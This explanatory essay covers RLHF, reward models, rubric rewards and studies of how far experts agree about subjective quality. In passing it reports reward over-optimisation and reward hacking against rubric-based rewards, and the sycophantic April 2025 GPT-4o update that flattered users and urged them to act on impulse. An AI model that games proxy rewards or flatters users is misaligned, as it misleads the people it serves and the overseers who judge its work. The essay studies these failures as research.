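# Can expert feedback keep teaching AI models subjective quality as the models improve?

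## How does human feedback train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its work. People compare outputs from the model, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, like whether an answer is helpful or a summary is good. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and developers have used some version of it to train most leading language models since then.

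The early raters were mostly contractors with no special knowledge of the subject. AI companies now also pay many professionals to judge outputs in their own fields. These experts matter most for work whose quality is subjective, meaning that only informed human judgement can settle it because no test or answer key exists. Fiction, essays, advice and research proposals are all like this to some degree. Whether experts can keep teaching models that write at least as well as they do depends a lot on how training uses their opinions.

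### The method, step by step

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't make it answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only this first stage of training names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 has also been through the later stages of training, called post-training. It names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

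Post-training usually starts with people writing good answers to a set of prompts, which the model learns to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT model, used about 13,000 prompts for this. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for something like tone or creativity there is no single correct answer to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore relies on such comparisons.

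Developers first sample two or more answers to the same prompt from the model. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Ideally they come from the current model or a closely related one, because models have different tendencies and the ratings should cover those of the model being trained.

A rater then reads the two answers and picks the better one. In many interfaces, the rater also scores how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale, though according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the rater only compares it with the other answer.

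Next comes the reward model. Developers usually take a copy of a language model, remove the last layer (the part that predicts the next token) and put in one that produces a single number. They then adjust the copy until its numbers fit the raters' choices. The rule that connects numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect this strength with some noise. If output A has the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

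P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that raters will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. A reward of 4 is therefore not "good" in any absolute sense, and a reward model can rank two bad stories correctly without showing that both are bad.

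To fit the reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair, the best fit is a gap of 1. The basic model treats disagreement as noise around one hidden score, so if raters split evenly, the best fit is a gap of zero whether they were all indifferent or half loved A and half couldn't stand it.

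Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads these answers: Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the total reward is

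R = r − β log(p_new / p_start)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities of that answer under the current model and under the model before this stage, and β sets how strict the penalty is. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was costs 2.3β. The penalty keeps the outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model trained on. Its score is only a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want, and past some point a higher score can stop meaning better work, which is called over-optimisation. Developers can also go round again, with new comparisons of the improved model's answers and a new reward model.

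Training uses a reward model because people are too slow to score every output. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged that having a person score all of it would be prohibitively expensive. The reward model learns from a limited number of human choices and then produces as many scores as the training needs. The language model therefore trains on predictions of the raters' opinions rather than directly on the opinions.

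### From backflips to chatbots

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors chose between video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each choice. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. One stated aim, which is probably still the best argument for the method, was to handle tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it.

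Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller model trained on these comparisons to the ones written by the posters in 61% of cases. For a model ten times the size that had only imitated the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. So feedback can take a model past the people it first copied. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to a wide range of instructions, using 40 contractors and comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred answers from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper describes the preferences used in training as those of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers.

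None of these experiments shows that a model can improve beyond the quality its raters can recognise. A backflip takes two seconds to judge and a summary of a Reddit post perhaps a minute or two, but a fifty-page research proposal is much harder to judge.

### Post-training in 2026

Comparisons by human raters are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers rely on verifiable rewards, which are scores from an objective check such as a known answer or a unit test (a small program that tests whether code works as intended). For much of the rest, they use rubrics and AI judges. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output, and an AI judge is a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of a human rater. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early example of using rubrics directly as the training reward in fields that require expert reasoning.

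*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to calculate a reward from a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things the output should do and negative for things it should avoid, and the AI judge marks each one as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight, with negative weights counted as positive. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives 5 for naming the controlling statute, 3 for answering the strongest counter-argument, 2 for a clear recommendation and −5 for citing a case that doesn't exist. A memo that skips the counter-argument but does everything else right earns (5 + 2 + 5)/15, or 0.8. If it also invents a case, it earns 7/15, or about 0.47.

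A written criterion can still be subjective. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Each criterion is tagged as either a hard rule or a looser principle. One hard rule is that the answer lists exactly five artefacts. Another is that it conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which two curators could easily disagree about.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, the company replaced the usual single-number reward model with the language model itself, which judges answers using rubrics. The report says this improved performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) similarly describes rule-based checkers for code and logic, an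 AI judge that compares answers with a fixed reference where no check exists, and a rubric judge for research reports.

Experts now write criteria as well as rate responses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training models on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, draw on subject-matter experts for the rubrics for AI agents. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, treats the rubric as another form of human feedback, in which developers ask people for their standard directly instead of inferring it from their choices, as RLHF does. Singh adds that getting a rubric from people is not easy. Language models also write many of the rubrics, sometimes from an ideal answer that the developers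 supply.

The choice of reward seems to matter much more for open-ended work than for mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained from the same base model with different rewards and training prompts. They all scored between 77.6% and 81.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems, but ranged from 29.9 to 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests. On a similar test, the gap remained after correcting for length and formatting. AI judges score these open-ended tests, and their scores, like the rewards, are only a stand-in for quality, but the judges alone seem unlikely to explain so wide a spread.

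### A proof, a legal memo and a short story

Subjectivity comes in degrees, and most real work has both objective and subjective qualities. A computer can verify that a mathematical proof is valid if someone writes it in a suitable formal language, but people can still disagree about whether the proof is clear or the theorem worth proving. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a correctness check doesn't determine what to reward in training or by how much, since developers may also care about style or length. Checking only the final answer can also let bad reasoning through, so some researchers add rubrics that penalise it.

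Part of a legal memo can be checked too, since a clerk could confirm that the cases exist and that the filing deadline is right. It takes a lawyer to judge whether the memo leads with the best argument or warns the client bluntly enough, and two good lawyers may disagree. Some of that judgement can evidently be written down as criteria, since *QUBRIC* (2026) cites a rubric-based benchmark for legal practice. But part of the memo's quality can't be judged when it is written. If it advises the client to fight and the client loses a year later, the loss is only weak evidence against the advice, because a client can follow sound advice and still lose through bad luck.

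Little about a short story can be checked beyond its length and topic. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories, a task they call "highly subjective". Their "expert" was a stronger AI model, and even its scores for the same story varied between gradings, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Some opinions about a story are still better than others. A plot that contradicts itself by accident is a flaw, and experienced readers will mostly say so. But some of what makes a story good becomes apparent on a second reading, or in whether anyone remembers it a year later, and a rater with ten minutes to compare two stories can't judge that.

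### Three separate problems

Expert feedback on this kind of work can fail for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

There may be no stable standard to learn. If equally qualified editors want different things from a story, the reward model will fit a compromise that might suit none of them. A single editor may also be inconsistent. Lambert notes that preferences can shift over a long run of labelling, while training treats each choice as independent. Even when comparing Reddit summaries, a task they had defined themselves, the researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

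Even when a clear standard exists, raters may also be unable to tell whether a piece of work meets it. For example, one of two research proposals may be better, but nobody can tell which in the time available, or at all. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all miss the same flaw, because they will agree on the wrong answer.

Raters may also be able to judge the outputs well, but the model produces far too many for them to judge. Ye and Benton study this case. Training directly on their stand-in expert's scores took up to roughly 100,000 graded samples. At ten minutes a story, a human editor would need more than eight years of full-time work to grade that many. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising work that is too hard or too plentiful for people to judge unaided.

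Hiring more editors helps with the shortage but not with flaws that no editor can detect. Software that points out hidden errors may help raters see more, but it can't supply a standard where people don't share one. In practice, these problems can be hard to tell apart. When two experts disagree about a proposal, there may be no right answer, or one of them may have spotted a mistake the other missed.

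## Do experts agree about quality?

In most studies, experts who judge the same work agree more often than they would by chance, but often only slightly more. For research proposals, their agreement can be no better than chance. How much this matters for training depends on why they disagree. One rater may have been inattentive, one may have known a fact that the other didn't, or their tastes may differ. In each case, the data show only that one person picked A and the other picked B.

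### Measuring agreement

A raw percentage can mislead, because two people who answer at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose two editors each accept 50 of the same 100 stories and give the same verdict on 70. If they had chosen at random, they would both accept about 25 stories and both reject about 25, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, or 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

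Stricter editors can agree more often and still have a lower kappa. If two editors each accept only 10 of the 100 stories, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 88, they have only four acceptances in common, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

Disagreement among experts also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Developers test a reward model by checking how often it predicts raters' choices on comparisons it didn't train on. Suppose that for every pair of stories, 70% of qualified editors prefer one and 30% prefer the other. A reward model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a randomly chosen editor 70% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing which editor it has to predict. Two randomly chosen editors would agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

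The same calculation also works backwards, from an agreement rate to the split in opinion behind it. The researchers who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed 73% of the time. If every comparison was equally contested, opinion split about 84 to 16 on each, and a perfect reward model would score 84%. If they were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would score only 73%. So a reward model that scores 73% on such a test might be as good as possible or might have room to improve. One with better judgement than the raters would even be marked wrong whenever it was right and they were wrong. Collecting several verdicts on each test pair helps because developers can then compare the model with the majority, but only where a clear majority exists.

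### AI safety research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much researchers agreed about the quality of proposals for AI safety research. The study recruited 10 researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field from another fellowship, MATS, and from the research centre Constellation. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals for them to judge, three for each of 45 questions.

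Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. Each first worked alone for about 18 minutes per set, scoring every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs and discussed their disagreements for about 12 minutes, after which both members of each pair revised their scores.

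The study compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had judged the same proposals but had not joined that person's discussion. Agreement on this measure would not rise if partners had only persuaded each other. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, where chance would give 50%. After discussion, it was 68%, counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. This is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.36.

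| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% therefore combines the effects of discussion and the confidence filter. Discussion did not improve agreement with outsiders across all the judgements, and the filter without discussion gave only 59%. The filter also discarded more than four-fifths of the comparisons. Averaging the two partners' solo scores gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that talking added something. They may be right, but the 68% rests on 58 comparisons. One researcher supplied 30 of them, and that person's agreement with outsiders was 62% on those, compared with 59% across all their solo judgements. With samples this small, the nine-point gap between filtered judgements with and without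 discussion could easily be luck.

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on it at 77%, compared with about 50% if researchers chose at random. The estimate is higher than the 68% agreement across all preferences that researchers held confidently after discussion, mainly because the benchmark keeps only clearer cases, in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Some pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often nobody else had scored both, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. This gave a result for 85 pairs, and the other seven tied. Their blog post on the study reports 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where someone outside the discussion had scored both proposals.

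Nineteen AI models judged the same 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 60%, just ahead of Kimi K3 with 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting. Its main weakness was pairs of proposals for the same question. It got only 31% of these right when it could see the question, compared with 69% of pairs from different questions. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the human labels came after a discussion and the models worked alone.

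### Short stories

Experts have agreed rather more about fiction than about research, though fiction may seem more subjective. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), eight writers and teachers of writing helped to devise 14 yes-or-no tests of a story, loosely based on the Torrance test, a psychological test of creativity. The tests include whether the ending feels natural and earned, and whether the story has a subtext. Ten other experts, including professors of creative writing and literary agents, then applied the tests to 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 written by AI models to the same plots. Three experts assessed each story, giving 2,016 verdicts.

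Agreement between the experts, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across the tests and averaged 0.41. The experts agreed least about whether a story was coherent and whether it balanced scene and summary. They agreed most about originality of theme and about subtext, which is surprising because coherence sounds more objective. They agreed more about the total number of tests a story passed, which correlated at 0.69 between experts, than about the individual tests. They therefore seem to have disagreed more about a story's particular strengths than about how good it was.

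But these stories were far apart in quality. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average, and those from the best AI model passed 30%. The same experts would probably have agreed less if they had compared two *New Yorker* stories. Training is closer to that case, because the answers in a pair usually come from similar models. As models improve and obvious failures become rare, experts may well disagree about the differences that remain.

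Psychologists have sometimes defined creativity by agreement among judges. In consensual assessment, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982, a piece of work is creative to the extent that judges who know the field independently agree that it is. The judges receive no list of criteria, and they rate the pieces relative to one another rather than against an absolute standard.

Panels like this can be very reliable even when their members often disagree, because reliability here refers to the panel's average score. If any two judges' scores correlate at r, the average of n judges has a reliability of

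nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.40 between judges, the average rating from ten judges has a reliability of 4/4.6, or 0.87. A second panel of ten would rank the work in much the same order, although two judges from either panel might disagree about many of the pieces.

People can evidently agree about quality without written criteria. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, looked at qualities of writing, such as "comic voice", that language models struggle to convey to one another in words. People agreed at least moderately on 76% of these qualities. But training in the field seems to matter. James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues (2008) compared ten experts with 106 novices on 205 poems, and the novices agreed poorly both with each other and with the experts. Experts may see things in a poem that novices miss, but they may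 also have picked up the same fashions from reading the same books and attending the same workshops. A high kappa can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reviewing the same paper twice

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has run larger experiments on expert agreement using real acceptance decisions. In 2014 and 2021, it sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. The 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

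Much of the agreement between committees would be expected by chance. NeurIPS rejects most papers, so committees deciding at random would have disagreed about only 35% of the 2021 papers. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.35. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that a second committee would have changed 20–25% of decisions at another conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Huang's method overestimated reviewers' consistency when tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

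Reviewers agree more about which work is bad than about which is best. When one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other accepted it only 15% of the time. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, but only three papers were on both lists. Similarly, in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and greater expertise made no difference.

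Part of this is arithmetic, since people who reject most things will often reject the same things by chance. But Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Higher review scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, but there was no significant correlation among the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrower range, which would weaken any correlation. Still, if the pattern holds for other kinds of work, expert feedback will be better at teaching a model to avoid poor work than at teaching it to turn good work into excellent work.

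### Do experts repeat their own verdicts?

Someone who answers the same question differently two weeks later probably isn't expressing a settled taste. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) found no earlier research on whether grant reviewers score a proposal the same way twice. They asked 83 experienced reviewers to score the same two proposals twice, two weeks apart, using written summaries of the proposals' strengths and weaknesses.

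All 83 reviewers scored the same outstanding proposal, and on average about half of the variation between their scores was still there two weeks later (an intraclass correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean that all of it persisted). For proposals with weaknesses, the average correlations were between 0.31 and 0.47, from groups of only 26 to 30 reviewers. Roughly half or more of the disagreement was therefore temporary. The rest could reflect differences in taste, but it could also reflect some reviewers' general habit of marking harshly. Judges of fiction may be more or less consistent than these reviewers.

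### Noise, missing information and taste

If experts disagree mostly through carelessness, they should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, and discussion should help mainly by making them reread the work. Their errors should also cancel out, so that adding raters makes the average more reliable. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Why do reviewers disagree?* that funders would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard for good reliability.

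Averaging works poorly when reviewers disagree because some of them lack information. If only one reviewer in ten knows that somebody has already run the proposed experiment, the other nine votes outweigh the informed one. Discussion should help a great deal here, and separate groups should move towards the same answer as long as each includes someone who knows the relevant fact.

When experts' tastes really differ, each rater will be fairly consistent over time. Adding raters then gives a more precise estimate of how opinion divides, but it doesn't turn a 60–40 split into a consensus. Discussion will either leave opinions unchanged or produce an agreement that a second group discussing the same work doesn't reach.

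The TASTE transcripts contain many examples of each. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal or both had found the text confusing. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. This is also missing information, but nobody has the answer until someone does the research. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, which is probably the closest to a difference in taste. Most of the rest fitted no category.

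The NeurIPS organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed 2021 papers what had happened. In 48% of the replies, they called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some cases had a clear answer because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close precedent that the other had missed.

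However, ignorance can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues also report that when co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though few people could know those papers better. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that hand-picked specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had predicted.

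Separating taste from carelessness is harder. In the Norwegian data, individual reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement and the applications for 24%, while 55% was unexplained. Cortes and Lawrence similarly found that, after allowing for harsh and generous markers, about half the variation in the 2014 scores was particular to one reviewer's view of one paper. Because a reviewer normally scores each piece of work only once, this remaining variation mixes lasting preferences with temporary lapses. Companies that buy expert ratings could separate the two fairly cheaply by asking raters to judge some of the pairs again a few weeks later. The little evidence from repeated scoring suggests that both are substantial.

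### Does discussion find the truth?

Discussion nearly always brings a group closer to agreement, so the useful test is whether it also brings the group closer to other groups that have discussed the same work. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported results from a study of grant panels in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a presentation at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Agreement among all reviewers was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, slightly worse than chance. The more time a panel spent discussing what the scores ought to mean, the more closely its members' scores converged. These results look much more like reviewers conforming to their own panel than discovering how good the applications were.

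Other studies have found similar but less stark results. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that studies of larger grant panels also found that discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable. The European research grants in that paper are a partial exception, since their reviewers agreed closely even before they met, possibly because the applications were already strong.

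Reviewers may move towards each other's scores even when no one dominates the discussion. Huang describes research on a language-processing conference in which reviewers' final scores depended largely on their initial scores and on how far these were from their colleagues' scores. Huang also cites a large randomised trial that found no evidence that whoever opened the discussion had an outsized influence on the result. Even if reviewers do conform, estimates in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* suggest that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

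Discussion is still useful when there is a fact to find. A reviewer who learns that a proof is wrong has a good reason to change their score, and a second panel that learned this would change its score too. When collecting training data, this is a reason to record each expert's verdict both before and after discussion, and to check the revised verdicts against those of people who weren't there. Even agreement between separate groups wouldn't prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, and a reward model could easily learn their standard.

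## What if experts and ordinary readers disagree?

Experts can agree with one another and still disagree with most of the people who use the work. A company then has to decide whose preferences to train on. If it puts everyone's ratings into one reward model, it may make this choice without meaning to. The clearest evidence of this split comes from fiction writing.

### Trained writers and general readers

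In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each imitation, writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content, and wrote up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same prompts. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage. For each of 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o by training a separate version on the author's complete books. Each version wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of that author.

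The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from an online recruitment site then judged the passages, though no writer judged their own work. Nobody told the judges which passages came from AI. Three writers and about 20 general readers compared each pair, choosing the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. When judging style, they also saw a passage by the real author.

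The study reports its results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means a group chose the AI passage more often than the human one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, this is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the ordinary odds are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the odds ratio is about 8.1. The table converts the ratios back into percentages and adds each group's kappa (agreement corrected for chance).

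| Passages and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

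With prompted models, the trained readers clearly preferred the human prose, while the general readers leaned towards the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's.

How far the gap closed depends on how the verdicts are counted. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed verdicts from the same 28 trained readers and 131 general readers, and counted only the majority verdict on each pair. By that count, the difference between the groups on quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, and the difference on style practically disappeared. But counting majorities exaggerates a group's preference. If each of three readers prefers the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will prefer it about 82% of the time. In the individual verdicts, the gap on quality fell from about 30 points to 12 and was still statistically significant.

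The trained readers seem to have shared a standard. They agreed most about quality after fine-tuning, when their choices were split 58 to 42 between AI and human passages. To reach a kappa of 0.67 with a split that even, they must have largely agreed about which human passages were better and which AI passages were, and a simple dislike of AI prose wouldn't produce that agreement.

The general readers may have agreed so little because their tastes vary or because they read hastily, although the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Their combined verdict is still informative. By the formula for panels in the previous section, 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08 have a joint reliability of roughly 0.62, compared with about 0.68 for three trained readers with a kappa of 0.41.

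The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is famous for long sentences. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective and particular images. Two of them independently criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. At least on style, training seems to help people notice things that others miss.

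The trained readers were partly noticing the habits of AI models. The more confidently a software detector labelled a prompted passage as AI-written, the less they liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The effect was much weaker among general readers. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning may therefore have won over the trained readers largely by removing the faults they had learned to recognise, which is an improvement but a narrower one than learning to write well.

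None of this shows that the trained readers were right. They were 25 to 35 years old and came from similar programmes. One compared AI's sameness to the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". The passages were too short to test plot or character. The task was to imitate an author, which probably favours a model trained on that author's complete books over a writer with 20 excerpts. Current models are much stronger than those of 2024, so the result for prompted models may no longer hold.

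The comparisons may not even have captured the trained readers' best judgement. In an interview afterwards, one reader recalled looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having picked the easier passage over the more original one. Experts who rate pairs quickly may fall back on a standard they wouldn't defend on reflection.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its users' ratings and its expert testers' doubts. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy.

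The training included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

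Some of OpenAI's own expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which they did not name as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company had good numbers and a few people's unfavorable impressions, and it went with the numbers. Three days after the rollout began, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started to restore the old version. OpenAI describes the release as "the wrong call" and has since promised to let impressions like these block a release even when user trials look good.

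The testers had noticed a fault that nobody was measuring, although they couldn't say exactly what it was. That is a good reason to listen to experts who can't fully explain their judgments. But this is a single case, told by the company in hindsight, and it doesn't show how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. These experts were also experienced designers of AI models who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, not, for example, counsellors judging advice to people in distress.

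User feedback after the release was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it changed its mind, so the episode doesn't simply show that users wanted flattery and experts didn't. A thumbs-up records only that somebody liked one answer when they read it, and the same person might well object on learning that the model praises everybody. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

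### What do public votes reward?

Public leaderboards collect judgements from many ordinary users. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) showed that the rankings changed noticeably when they were adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

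The following year, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that gave longer and more heavily formatted answers than usual. LMArena later complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder also reports that the standard version ranked only 32nd a few days later. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* found that the experimental version lost places after an adjustment for style, emotional tone and emoji. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models privately on the site and disclosed only selected scores.

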